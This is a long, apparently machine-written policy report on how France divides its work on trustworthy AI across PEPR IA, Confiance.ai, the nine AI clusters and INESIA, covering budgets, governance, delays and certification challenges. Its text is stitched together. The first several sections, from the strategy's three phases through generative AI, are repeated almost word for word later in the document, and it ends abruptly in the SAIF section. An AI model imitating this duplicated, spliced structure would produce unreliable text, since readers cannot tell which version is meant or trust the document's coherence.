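# PEPR IA, Confiance.ai, the AI clusters and INESIA: how France divides the work on trustworthy AI

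## PEPR IA and its place in France's national AI strategy

PEPR IA is the French state's research programme on artificial intelligence. PEPR stands for *programme et équipements prioritaires de recherche*, a priority research programme, and France runs others on subjects such as cybersecurity and digital health. PEPR IA has a budget of €73 million over six years. Three public research organisations lead it: CEA, the atomic and alternative energies commission, which also works on electronics and software; CNRS, the national centre for scientific research; and Inria, the national institute for computer science. Much of the programme concerns "trustworthy AI", which here roughly means AI that keeps working when conditions change, resists attack and keeps private data private.

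Other public bodies in France also use the phrase "trustworthy AI" for their own work. Confiance.ai was an industrial programme that ran from 2021 to 2024. Nine university-based AI clusters do research and teaching. INESIA, which the government announced in January 2025, evaluates AI models. All belong to one national strategy, but they joined it at different times and through different budget lines, which explains much of how they relate to each other.

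### The three phases of the strategy

President Emmanuel Macron presented France's national AI strategy on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France, according to the Ministère de l'Économie's *France 2030* (2021), shortly after the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered a report on the subject. The fullest public account of what followed is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court.

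The first phase, from 2018 to 2022, was mostly about research. The state planned to spend €1.5 billion and committed a little under €1.3 billion, nearly half of it on research, including four new interdisciplinary AI institutes. A smaller strand for the economy funded two "grand challenges". One was about how to secure, certify and make reliable the systems that use AI, and it led to Confiance.ai.

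The government announced the second phase in November 2021, with €1.5 billion of public money, to spread AI through the economy. Most of it started only in 2023, after budget cuts and a hurried shift towards generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound). The final budget was €1.06 billion. About two thirds of that went to research and higher education, the budget line that includes both PEPR IA and the AI clusters. INESIA falls under another line, for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI.

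A third phase began in February 2025. Its four priorities, in the order listed, are computing power, talent, wider use of AI and trustworthy AI. The Cour des comptes found that the sums announced for this phase were far below those for the earlier phases. The state was still awarding funding in June 2026, when it named 28 more winners of a call for ambitious applied projects, according to the Direction générale des Entreprises' *28 nouveaux lauréats de l'Appel à projets Pionniers de l'IA*.

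Confiance.ai, PEPR IA and INESIA draw on three separate funding lines in the national AI strategy, one from its first phase and two from its second. These lines were not designed together as a single plan for trustworthy AI.

### Who decides, who pays and who carries out

The national AI coordinator steers the strategy from the economy ministry's business directorate, with a staff of little more than one deputy, and chairs the monthly committees that prepare each decision. The secretariat-general for investment (SGPI) formally decides whether to invest. It runs the €54 billion France 2030 investment plan on the prime minister's behalf. Investments above €15 million also need approval from France 2030's executive committee and the prime minister, which takes several months.

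France 2030 funds PEPR IA and the clusters through ANR, the national research agency, which runs the calls for projects, convenes the juries, signs the contracts, pays the grants and monitors the work. CEA, CNRS and Inria lead PEPR IA, and their researchers carry out the research with colleagues from the universities.

Inria has roles at more than one level of this arrangement. It has coordinated the strategy's research strand since 2019, and in April 2024 the government extended that role to higher education. It also co-leads PEPR IA, employs some of the programme's researchers and belongs to INESIA. This may well make it easier to share information, but the Cour des comptes still described the division of roles and the sharing of information between the coordinator, Inria and the other parties as a challenge. Its main example was ANR's part in tracking results. The court wanted a secretariat-general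 for AI under the prime minister, with authority over the bodies involved and the budget.

### How the programme came about

In a mission letter, the government gave CEA, CNRS and Inria two months to set up a programme. *PEPR IA*, a short history by LISN, a computer science laboratory that shares a team with Inria, dates the letter to 14 December 2022. The year must be a slip for 2021, because the same history puts the file's arrival at ANR in March 2022. CNRS's *Plan IA* (2022), a set of slides from 1 February of that year, gives the due date as 14 February, exactly two months after the letter.

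With so little time, the three directors held what LISN calls an "express national consultation", which drew 252 replies. The directors and five outside experts reduced these to nine topics, each with enough researchers to form a consortium, and the nine groups wrote short proposals. Independent experts approved them in the summer of 2022. The long versions followed in spring 2023 and the contracts that autumn, with attention throughout to what LISN describes as delicate balances between institutions and regions. PEPR IA officially launched on 25 March 2024, more than two years after the letter.

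This procedure differs from an ordinary competition. Bruno Bonnell, then head of the SGPI, explained in CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle, un grand programme de recherche* (2024) that the state sets a direction and trusts the research organisations to rally their own communities around it.

The nine projects involve more than 50 research teams and fall under three themes. The first is frugal and embedded AI, which needs little energy or data, or runs inside a device such as a sensor. The second is trustworthy and distributed AI, where "distributed" means that many machines share the learning or the computing. The third is the mathematical foundations of the field. Gabriel Peyré, a mathematician who sat on the expert committee, lists all nine projects in a set of slides (Peyré (2024), in *AI@CNRS*). Four of them bear on trust:

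- FOUNDRY works on the theory of robustness: how a model can withstand attacks, corrupted data and a changing environment while staying fair and protecting privacy.
- SAIF applies formal verification to AI, that is, mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set.
- REDEEM studies decentralised learning, and how to keep it secure and resilient.
- CAUSALI-T-AI studies causality in machine learning, so that a model can pick up causes and not only correlations.

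The remaining five deal with frugal algorithms, electronics and applied mathematics. Other research programmes also work on trust. For the Rennes workshop *Atelier aux Transnumériques 2026* (2026), REDEEM worked with a privacy project from the cybersecurity programme and a project on safe and fair machine learning from the digital health programme.

### Money spent and results so far

The nine projects share about €43 million. According to Peyré, about €12 million more goes to research chairs meant to attract scientists from abroad, and a similar sum to later calls for projects. Most of the small remainder presumably goes to events and to bringing results closer to the market, which LISN lists as other uses of the budget.

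The Cour des comptes reports that by 30 June 2025 the state had committed €61.5 million and paid out €25 million. That is 41% of the money committed, compared with 26% for the research and higher education strand as a whole. The pace looks normal for a programme whose budget runs from 2023 to 2029, according to CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)*. The delay came before the first contract, with nearly two years between the announcement and the first commitment of funds. The court blames this partly on the complexity of France 2030 and partly on the care taken in assessing projects.

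The court counts 150 researchers involved, 150 new doctoral students and nearly 90 papers accepted at conferences, two thirds of them leading ones. The paper count is the more informative figure, because the first two almost exactly match those Peyré gave in 2024 ("more than 150" of each), and LISN expected recruiting those doctoral students to take five or six years. Either the programme filled nearly all its places at once, or the court reported a target as if it had been achieved.

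A count of papers also does not show what the research has established. The programme publicly reviewed its progress at the PEPR IA Days in Rennes, from 22 to 24 June 2026. In its announcement of the event, PEPR IA (2026) promised a review of the first nine projects but gave no findings.

### Generative AI, the late arrival

The Cour des comptes notes that the programme, which took shape from late 2021, reflected the priorities of that time, and that generative AI did not come up as one of them despite wide consultation.

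LISN's defence is that generative AI was still a specialist subject at the time. This is only partly fair, because French public research already had expertise in it. French public researchers had played a major part in BigScience, the project behind the language model Bloom, which the Cour des comptes rates as similar in performance to GPT-3 and counts among the scientific successes of the strategy's first phase. I suspect the selection method was partly to blame, because a two-month search for topics that already have a critical mass of researchers will tend to find established fields.

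## PEPR IA and its place in France's national AI strategy

PEPR IA is the French state's research programme on artificial intelligence, with a budget of €73 million over six years. PEPR stands for *programme et équipements prioritaires de recherche*, a type of priority research programme that France also runs on subjects such as cybersecurity and digital health. Three public research organisations jointly lead PEPR IA: CEA, the atomic and alternative energies commission, which also works on electronics and software; CNRS, the national centre for scientific research; and Inria, the national institute for computer science. Much of the programme concerns "trustworthy AI", which here means roughly that a system keeps working when conditions change, resists attack and keeps private data private.

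Other public bodies in France use the same phrase for their own work. Confiance.ai was an industrial programme that ran from 2021 to 2024. Nine university-based AI clusters do research and teaching. INESIA, which the government announced in January 2025, evaluates AI models. All of them are part of the national AI strategy, but they joined it at different times and are funded through different budget lines.

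### The three phases of the strategy

President Emmanuel Macron presented France's national AI strategy at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018, according to the Ministère de l'Économie's *France 2030* (2021). The mathematician Cédric Villani had delivered a report on AI shortly before. The fullest public account of what followed is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court.

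The first phase ran from 2018 to 2022 and was mostly about research. The state planned to spend €1.5 billion and committed a little under €1.3 billion, nearly half of it on research, including four new interdisciplinary AI institutes. A smaller strand for the economy paid for two "grand challenges". Confiance.ai came out of one of these, which aimed to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable.

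In November 2021, the government announced the second phase of the strategy, with €1.5 billion of public money to spread AI through the economy. Most of it started only in 2023, after budget cuts and a hurried turn towards generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound). The final budget was €1.06 billion. About two thirds of that went to research and higher education, the budget line that covers both PEPR IA and the AI clusters. INESIA comes under a separate line for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI.

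The third phase of the national AI strategy began in February 2025. Its four priorities are computing power, talent, wider use of AI and, listed last, trustworthy AI. The Cour des comptes found that the sums announced for this phase were far below those for the earlier phases. In June 2026, the state named 28 more winners of a call for ambitious applied projects, according to the Direction générale des Entreprises' *28 nouveaux lauréats de l'Appel à projets Pionniers de l'IA*.

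Confiance.ai, PEPR IA and INESIA draw on three separate lines, one from the first phase and two from the second, and did not start out as parts of a single plan for trustworthy AI.

### Who decides, who pays and who carries out

The national AI coordinator steers the strategy from the economy ministry's business directorate, with little more than one deputy for staff, and chairs the monthly committees that prepare each decision. The SGPI, the secretariat-general for investment, formally decides whether to invest. It runs the €54 billion France 2030 investment plan on the prime minister's behalf. Investments above €15 million also need approval from France 2030's executive committee and the prime minister, which takes several months.

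France 2030 funds PEPR IA and the clusters, and ANR, the national research agency, manages the funding. ANR runs the calls for projects, convenes the juries, signs the contracts, pays the grants and monitors the work. CEA, CNRS and Inria lead PEPR IA, and their researchers do the research with university colleagues.

Inria has roles at more than one level of this arrangement. It has coordinated the research strand of the whole strategy since 2019, and in April 2024 the government extended that role to higher education. It also co-leads PEPR IA and belongs to INESIA. This may well help the bodies share information, though the Cour des comptes still described the sharing of roles and information between the coordinator, Inria and the other participants as a challenge, notably for ANR in tracking project performance. The court wanted a secretariat-general for AI under the prime minister, with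 authority over the bodies involved and the budget.

### How the programme came about

In a mission letter, the government asked CEA, CNRS and Inria to set up a programme within two months. LISN's *PEPR IA*, a short history by a computer science laboratory that shares a team with Inria, dates the letter to 14 December 2022, but the year must be a slip for 2021. The same history has the file reaching ANR in March 2022, and CNRS's *Plan IA* (2022), a set of slides from 1 February 2022, gives the due date as 14 February, exactly two months after the letter.

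With so little time, the three directors held what LISN calls an "express national consultation", which drew 252 replies. The directors and five experts reduced these to nine topics, each with enough researchers to form a consortium. The nine groups wrote short proposals, which independent experts approved in the summer of 2022. The long versions followed in spring 2023 and the contracts that autumn. The programme officially launched on 25 March 2024, more than two years after the letter.

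PEPR IA differs from an ordinary competition. The state sets a direction and trusts the research organisations to rally their own communities around it, as Bruno Bonnell, then head of the SGPI, explained in CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle, un grand programme de recherche* (2024).

The nine projects involve more than 50 research teams and fall under three themes. The first is frugal and embedded AI, which needs little energy or data, or runs inside a device such as a sensor. The second is trustworthy and distributed AI, where "distributed" means that many machines share the learning or the computing. The third is the mathematical foundations of the field. The mathematician Gabriel Peyré (2024), in *AI@CNRS*, lists all nine projects, having sat on the expert committee that helped to choose the topics. Four of them bear on trust:

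- FOUNDRY works on the theory of robustness: how a model can withstand attacks, corrupted data and a changing environment while staying fair and protecting privacy.
- SAIF applies formal verification to AI, that is, mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set.
- REDEEM studies decentralised learning, and how to keep it secure and resilient.
- CAUSALI-T-AI studies causality in machine learning, the difference between what causes an outcome and what merely accompanies it.

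The remaining five deal with frugal algorithms, electronics and mathematics. The Cour des comptes describes the purpose of the trust theme as controlling the risk of a runaway AI, but the four trust topics are about reliability, and none of them obviously addresses that risk.

Other research programmes also work on trustworthy AI. PEPR IA's REDEEM project held its Rennes workshop, *Atelier aux Transnumériques 2026* (2026), with a privacy project from the cybersecurity programme and a project on safe and fair machine learning from the digital health programme.

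### Money spent and results so far

The nine projects share about €43 million. According to Peyré, about €12 million more goes to research chairs meant to attract scientists to France, and a similar amount to later calls for projects. LISN also lists events and bringing results closer to the market as uses of the budget, and these presumably account for the small remainder.

The Cour des comptes reports that by 30 June 2025 the state had committed €61.5 million to PEPR IA and paid out €25 million. Payments stood at 41% of commitments, against 26% for the research and higher education strand as a whole. CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* says the budget runs from 2023 to 2029, so this pace looks normal. The delay came earlier, in the nearly two years between the programme's announcement and the first commitment of funds. The court attributes such delays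 to the complexity of France 2030 and, in part, to the state's wish to assess projects rigorously.

The court counts 150 researchers involved, 150 new doctoral students and nearly 90 papers accepted at conferences, two thirds of them leading ones. The number of papers is more informative than the other two figures, which almost exactly match those Peyré gave in 2024, even though LISN expected hiring the doctoral students to take five or six years. Either the programme filled nearly all its places at once, or the court reported a target as a result.

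A count of papers also doesn't show what the research has established. The programme invited its community to Rennes for the second PEPR IA Days, from 22 to 24 June 2026. In the announcement, PEPR IA (2026) promised a review of the first nine projects but reported no findings.

### Generative AI, the late arrival

The programme took shape from late 2021 and reflected the priorities of that time. The Cour des comptes notes that generative AI was not among them, despite the wide consultation.

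LISN's defence is that few people knew of generative AI at the time. This is only partly fair, because some of the expertise existed. The BigScience project, which the court counts as a scientific success of the strategy's first phase, produced Bloom, a language model similar in performance to GPT-3. The selection method probably contributed to the problem, because a two-month search for topics that already have a critical mass of researchers will tend to find established fields.

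The strategy responded to generative AI faster outside PEPR IA. Its second phase set aside €136 million for the field, mostly for building models and the computing power behind them. The response within PEPR IA has been smaller. SHARP, the project on frugal algorithms, plans to make generative models cheaper and easier to reuse. In 2024 Peyré also announced a €2 million call for humanities and social science research on how generative models affect work, law, ethics and security, and a €6 million call for research on the mathematics of generative AI.

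The second of these opened in November 2024 under a broader title, "Mathematics of deep learning". SCAI's *PEPR IA* (2024), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre, lists funding of between €600,000 and €1 million per project, for three to four years. The results came in December 2025. ANR's *Appel à projets* (2025) lists eight projects proposed for funding, four of which have generative AI or generative models in their titles.

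This only partly closes the gap. The call accounts for about 8% of the programme's budget and belongs to the mathematics theme, not the trust theme. One of the four projects, THEOREM, aims to make generative models perform better, which does not necessarily make them more reliable. PRODIGE-AI, which runs from 2026 to 2030, is closer to the question of trust. It starts from the premise that guarantees about how generative models work "remain preliminary", according to *PEPR PRODIGE-IA*, the project page of MALICE, a research team in Saint-Étienne. PEPR IA will probably not supply such guarantees for a chatbot until the end of the decade.

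### Research, engineering, certification and evaluation

In the launch release, CEA promised that the trust theme would yield methods for making AI systems reliable, evaluating them and "qualifying" them against regulatory requirements. It also said the programme would run from fundamental research to proofs of concept. Making a system reliable, evaluating it and qualifying it are different jobs, and a proof of concept completes only the first. A car with a camera behind the windscreen can illustrate the difference. A neural network examines the images, and when it detects a pedestrian ahead, the car brakes.

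Researchers study what can be known about such a network, such as whether one can prove that a slight change in brightness will never make a pedestrian disappear from its output. Engineers have long used mathematical proof for critical software, but Inria's *[S]afe [AI] through [F]ormal Methods* explains that it falls short here because the networks are very large, their behaviour is uncertain, and the property to prove is hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. PEPR IA and the AI clusters both do this research, which produces theorems, algorithms and prototype tools.

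Engineering starts from the product, such as a car with a camera. The carmaker has to decide at what speeds and in what weather the camera must work, how many images of rain at night the training data should contain, what the car does when the lens is dirty, and what records a later team will need to trace a fault. This work produces a method that ordinary development teams can follow. Confiance.ai did this work, and *Industrial and responsible AI* (SystemX, 2026) announces that the institute SystemX is now building on it for generative and hybrid AI.

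In certification, a third party checks the braking system, or the process used to build it, against set requirements and attests in writing that it meets them. Approval authorities and certification bodies do this work, not PEPR IA, Confiance.ai or INESIA.

Evaluation means measuring how a system performs. For example, a laboratory plays ten thousand recorded street scenes to the car's camera and counts how often the car fails to brake and how often it brakes for a shadow. The laboratory reports the results, but they don't authorize or certify the car. INESIA is the public institute for this kind of work, though it evaluates AI models rather than braking systems.

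None of these can replace another. A perfect score on ten thousand scenes doesn't prove that the car will handle the next one correctly. A proof that covers small changes in brightness doesn't cover a pedestrian carrying a mattress. A certificate is only as good as its requirements, and if those are limited to a test score and orderly documentation, the car can pass without any proof.

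## The 3IA institutes and the AI clusters

PEPR IA and the AI clusters both pay for research, sometimes on the same subjects, but they distribute the money differently. PEPR IA funds a programme: a project such as SAIF brings together teams from around the country to work on one question, in this case how to prove properties of neural networks. A cluster is a place. The state gives a university money for research chairs, courses and company partnerships around its own site, and the people who hold the chairs may work on quite unrelated questions. (A chair is a grant that lets one researcher run a small team for several years.)

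The same researcher can draw on both cluster and PEPR IA funding, because a university or national research organisation usually pays the researcher's salary. A cluster chair can then fund one doctoral student while a PEPR IA project funds another in the same laboratory. According to a CNRS brochure from March 2026, the laboratories that CNRS runs jointly with its partners host most of the people supported by the strategy's research funding, including funding for the clusters.

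Gabriel Peyré, the mathematician who helped to choose PEPR IA's topics, is also deputy scientific director of Prairie, the Paris institute that became a cluster. But PEPR IA and cluster funding don't always reach the same cities. MALICE, the Saint-Étienne team involved in PEPR IA's PRODIGE-AI project, has no cluster nearby. *Clusters IA*, a May 2024 survey by the news agency AEF info, reports that Lyon and Saint-Étienne submitted their own bid and lost. A policy of funding places has to leave some out, but a programme can still pick teams there.

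ANR manages the two separately: ANR's *L’IA en France* (2025) names one manager for PEPR IA and another for the clusters.

### From four institutes to nine clusters

The AI clusters grew out of the 3IA institutes (*instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle*). In April 2019 an international jury chose four, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, but their work began in earnest only in 2021. Together they had 150 chairs, from 48 in Paris to 24 in Toulouse. Inria estimates that over four years the institutes and their partners brought together more than 500 researchers, paid for nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year.

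The Cour des comptes thinks the jury gave the proposed projects too much weight relative to the institutions behind them, which may be why a university as large as Paris-Saclay did not get the 3IA label. In 2020 the state set up 43 more chairs, many of which went to centres without the label, including one at Paris-Saclay. France now had two classes of AI centre with no clear difference in purpose, and in 2023 the court asked the state to define what each was for.

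The state responded with a single new label, "AI cluster". ANR published the call for AI clusters on 15 June 2023 and later described the selection, with dates, in *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster*. The four 3IA institutes could submit a full application directly, while other applicants had to send a letter of intent first. ANR received 16 letters, and eight candidates went on to submit full applications.

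Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president at the defence company Helsing, co-chaired the 16-member jury. Three jurors reported on each application, and the jury then sent the candidates eight questions and heard each of them for 75 minutes. All four institutes succeeded, two of them only after revising their plans. Five of the eight newcomers also succeeded, and two of those had to revise their plans.

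Near the end of this process, the state cut the budget from €450 million to €360 million, or 20%, according to the Cour des comptes. ANR gives the starting figure as €500 million, which would make the cut 28%. The state also shortened the projects from seven years to five. Annual funding therefore rose, from €64 million or €71 million under the original plan, depending on the starting figure, to €72 million. Grenoble had asked for nearly €100 million and got €70 million, which is about €14 million a year in both cases if the request covered seven years.

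### The nine clusters and the companies behind them

President Macron announced the winners on 21 May 2024. The budgets, specialities and private contributions below come from the Cour des comptes. The percentages must be shares of the state's funding, since two exceed 100%.

| Cluster | Lead institution | State funding | Speciality | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI (former 3IA) | Université PSL, Paris | €75 million | Health, society, digital humanities | 33% |
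| MIAI (former 3IA) | Université Grenoble Alpes | €70 million | Systems, energy, industry | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC Paris | €70 million | Economics, management, engineering | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | €35 million | Law, society and ethics, biosciences and health | 42% |
| ENACT | Universities of Lorraine and Strasbourg | €30 million | Human–AI interaction, materials, health | 48% |
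| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | €20 million | Physics, health (cancer) | 220% |
| ANITI (former 3IA) | Université de Toulouse | €20 million | Aeronautics, transport | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur (former 3IA) | Université Côte d'Azur, Nice | €20 million | Health, observation and environment | 222% |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | €20 million | Cybersecurity, environment | 45% |
| **Total** | | **€360 million** | | |

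The total is almost five times the budget of PEPR IA. The Cour des comptes approves of the specialities and thinks they could make the clusters complement each other if the state steers them well. That may be optimistic, since five of the nine list health as a speciality. Several clusters also work on trust. Toulouse defines itself entirely by it, Rennes works on security, and Grenoble told AEF info that its unifying theme was embedded, generative, frugal and reliable AI, which overlaps heavily with two of PEPR IA's three themes.

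The court also credits the state for the private money, which at most clusters far exceeded the call's 20% minimum. By the table's percentages, companies would contribute roughly €210 million, but more than 40% of that would go to Paris-Saclay and Nice, which have two of the smallest grants. Both clusters' percentages look like misprints for 22%, although Nice's is plausible because the cluster announced in 2024 that it expected €75 million from companies over seven years.

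These figures are for planned funding. The Nice institute valued its industrial collaborations in its previous period, from 2019 to 2023, at nearly €16 million. It would need about €44 million in five years to reach 222%.

Four of the companies that founded Confiance.ai also co-fund clusters. Airbus supports Toulouse and Rennes, Renault supports Toulouse, and Thales supports the Sorbonne and Rennes. Safran supports Paris-Saclay and Rennes, and its defence and space business is a partner in Lorraine and Strasbourg. Three of the four companies that the court lists for Rennes are Confiance.ai founders. These companies can fund research in a cluster and then use it in their own engineering, without a ministry having to connect the two.

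### Toulouse, where the kinds of work meet

Toulouse is a good test of whether research, engineering, certification and evaluation really are separate. It has Europe's largest aerospace industry, and ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, has worked on trustworthy AI there since 2019. Just after the award, the Université de Toulouse (2024) reported that ANITI had 16 laboratories, 300 researchers, 35 industrial partners and more than 1,200 publications.

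ANITI's best-known link with industry is DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French-Canadian project. ANITI runs it with two organisations in Montreal and IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research institute in Toulouse with industrial and academic members. Academics and company staff work side by side every day in what IRT Saint Exupéry's *Dossier de presse ANITI* (2021) calls a "startup laboratory". The eight "integrative programmes" of the new cluster are meant to copy and extend this way of working.

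*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), by DEEL's certification group, sets out why machine learning is so hard to certify. Although ANITI co-runs DEEL, the paper gives industry's account of the problem. It lists 28 contributors, none under a university. Sixteen work for companies such as Airbus, Thales, Renault and the railway operator SNCF, six for the state's defence procurement agency, two for the aerospace research centre ONERA and four for IRT Saint Exupéry. University mathematicians and computer scientists appear in the acknowledgements, as members of DEEL's core team.

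The group looked only at systems that finish learning before they enter service, and left out cybersecurity. It also used "certification" in a broad sense that doesn't require an outside authority. Even within those limits it found seven main challenges:

- how to estimate the probability of failure
- how to keep the system working when something goes wrong
- how to specify what the system should do
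- how to ensure that the data are good and representative
- how to explain its outputs
- how to make it robust
- how to verify it

Neural networks pose a new verification problem. Conventional software follows written instructions, so engineers can check that their tests have run every line of code. A neural network's behaviour depends on its data, and almost any single image will run all of the code, so passing this check is little evidence that the network is right. Engineers cannot test every possible image, and automated tests need a way to determine the correct answer for each one, which is hard to build without more machine learning.

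In 2021, methods for proving a property of a trained network mostly worked only on small networks. Engineers can instead build a property in from the start, such as a limit on how much the output may change when the input changes slightly. But in deep networks that limit is hard to calculate accurately, and the estimates are too loose to be useful. Delseny and colleagues called their results preliminary and posed the difficulties as research questions, including when it is safe to stop testing.

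The best argument for funding a place is probably that mathematicians from the Toulouse laboratories sat in the same meetings as the certification specialists and took these questions back to their own work. A national programme can also invite companies to its meetings, but it can't easily put everyone in the same building.

ANITI, in Toulouse, also has links to engineering and certification. In slides from November 2024, ANITI (2024) lists Confiance.ai among its routes to industry, along with 50 seconded engineers and 25 doctoral students on CIFRE contracts, which place them in companies. The trade publication ActuIA reports that ANITI and Confiance.ai have a partnership agreement whose subjects include hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with logical or mathematical rules. ANITI's slides also mention work on certification standards, including ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine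 learning in aviation. The research topics that ANITI advertises to scientists from abroad include evaluating the reliability and limits of large language models, which is close to INESIA's work.

So the division of work is clear for certification but less clear elsewhere. People in Toulouse do research, help to develop engineering methods, study evaluation and contribute to standards, but ANITI is not a certifier. Regulators such as EASA, the European aviation safety agency, approve aircraft. A member of EASA's staff reviewed the white paper.

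Toulouse has the lowest share of private co-funding, at exactly the 20% minimum, or about €4 million, which is surprising for such an industrial city. This may be because companies there already pay for this kind of research through IRT Saint Exupéry, whose members helped fund DEEL. ANITI reports a total budget of €90 million, including €10 million from the Occitanie region and €4 million from the Toulouse metropolitan authority.

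### Delays, temporary posts and unclear roles

The state announced the clusters in November 2021 and committed the first money in November 2024. The Cour des comptes considers this far too long. It blames the complexity and careful assessment that also slowed PEPR IA, as well as the habit of waiting for annual events such as the VivaTech trade fair to confirm decisions. Judging by ANR's calendar, the assessment appears to have caused the smaller part of the delay. ANR published the call about 19 months after the announcement. The selection took ten months, including the extra round that the budget cut made necessary, and the prime minister signed the decision six months later.

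The court also says that candidates waited two years after submitting their bids, but by ANR's dates the wait was about one year. By 30 June 2025 the state had paid out only €61 million of the €360 million, although bridging funds had kept the four original institutes running. ANITI didn't hold its cluster's launch event until July 2025 (ANITI, 2025).

Staffing is a more lasting problem. The grants mostly pay for temporary contracts and hourly teaching, and the court argues that competitive calls are a poor way to build degree courses, because a university can't recruit permanent professors with money that runs out in five years. The state had a partial remedy, a €40 million fund for chairs at universities that agreed to create permanent posts, but postponed it to the third phase of the strategy without spending any of the money.

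The court criticises unclear roles across the strategy, and the clusters have the same problem. Inria steers them, and two directorates of the higher education ministry follow their progress, alongside ANR and the national AI coordinator. The court cites Inria's part in monitoring and evaluating the clusters as an example of a role that still needs settling. It doesn't spell out that Inria would be helping to judge its own work, since, according to AEF info, it is a partner in at least five of the nine clusters.

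There may have been no coordinator for part of this time. In a written question to the government, Antoine Valentin, an opposition member of parliament, says the post was vacant for eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026 (Valentin (2026), in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*). He attributes this to the Cour des comptes, but its report came out in November 2025, before the vacancy ended, so it can't be the source for the full eight months. Valentin asked which decisions the vacancy had delayed.

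The court still sees the clusters as an improvement on the 3IA institutes. All the centres now have the same status, universities have a central role, and the funding lasts five years instead of four. The clusters' work also includes teaching, which was planned for the first phase but never carried out.

ANR was due to measure the first results in 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published any by early December. The targets the court reports all concern teaching. The clusters trained 39,200 people in 2023 and are meant to train 101,600 a year by 2030, with the number of bachelor's students almost quadrupling to 34,000. The number of doctoral students, who do much of the research, is meant to rise only from 2,200 to 3,600.

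## From mathematical proof to certified product: PEPR IA and Confiance.ai

While PEPR IA and the clusters mostly start from research questions, Confiance.ai started from a problem that French industry already had. Engineers could build a prototype that inspected welds or analyzed aerial photographs, but they didn't know how to put it into a product that could hurt somebody if it failed. From January 2021 to September 2024, Confiance.ai developed methods and tools for doing this.

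### The Grand Défi and the 13 founders

Confiance.ai was the technology part of the Grand Défi, the state's "grand challenge" on reliable AI. The other two dealt with standards and the evaluation of applications, according to the programme's final white paper, Morvan's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024).

Nine companies and four research organisations founded Confiance.ai. The companies were Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The research organisations were CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, and SystemX ran the programme. According to the launch release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), the budget was €45 million over four years, including €30 million from the state. The release also lists more than 300 full-time equivalents. This figure is probably the total person-years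 for the whole programme, because 300 people for four years would leave only €37,500 a year for each.

The founders gave the programme problems of their own to work on. *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), a release from that October, lists the first six: understanding a street scene from a camera, inspecting welds, forecasting demand for liquid air, interpreting aerial photographs, carrying out visual inspections in factories, and helping drones avoid collisions.

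The clearest success came at Air Liquide, which uses cameras to count bottles outdoors. Its model was trained mostly on sunny daytime images and miscounted at night and in the rain. IRT SystemX built a library called NeuralDE that cleans up each image before the model receives it, for instance by removing raindrops. According to SystemX, this halved the counting error at night and raised precision above 98% without retraining, and Air Liquide has put the library into production. But the programme was aimed at systems whose errors could injure people, and miscounting bottles causes only stock-keeping errors.

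Renault's case is closer to that purpose. Its engineers had already shown that AI could check the welds on a vehicle frame, but quality managers were reluctant to use it for checks done by human operators, especially on critical welds. The programme's partners tested the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring. This was the first time they had applied their whole evaluation method to one case. *Confiance.ai Day*, an account by CEA's digital technology institute, CEA-List, gives no figures for the test and does not report whether the managers changed their minds.

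### The catalogue and the association that inherited it

On 7 March 2024, the partners opened their method and tools to outsiders. The method guides a team from specifying an AI component to operating and maintaining it. The catalogue contained more than 60 software components that the programme had evaluated, about half of which it had also developed. Generative AI was missing, as it had been from PEPR IA's first topics, though Morvan's white paper argues that some of the results still apply to it.

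Six of the founders (Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) then spent a year preparing a permanent organisation to continue this work. They set up the European Trustworthy AI Association in Brussels in September 2025. By November it had more than 30 member organisations and had published about 30 open-source releases, according to its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025).

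The association also ran a public challenge using weld images from "a major European car manufacturer", presumably Renault. Over a few months, more than a thousand submissions raised the best "trust score" from 30 to 85. The manufacturer chose what counted towards the score, so the gain reflects progress on that company's requirements and may not carry over to another factory.

For 2026 the association planned to recruit across Europe, add tools from its members and contribute to standards. There is little public evidence of how these plans went. The association looked for partners at a matchmaking event for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Its profile for the event, b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*, described the portfolio it had inherited from Confiance.ai. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, online in July 2026, presents the association as the body that maintains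 and spreads Confiance.ai's results. Neither page gives a number of users, which would be the best measure of whether the catalogue is still in use now that Confiance.ai has ended.

### SAIF and CEA's part in it

PEPR IA's SAIF project takes a mathematical approach to the same problem. It held its first meeting on 23 November 2023, four months before PEPR IA's official launch. Caterina Urban of Inria coordinates it with Zakaria Chihani of CEA. The project includes three Inria teams, one CEA team and three university laboratories.

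SAIF's *Safe AI through Formal Methods* (2023) sets out three objectives: to find ways of specifying what a learned system should do, to verify larger and more varied models, and to use formal methods when designing models so that they are easier to verify.

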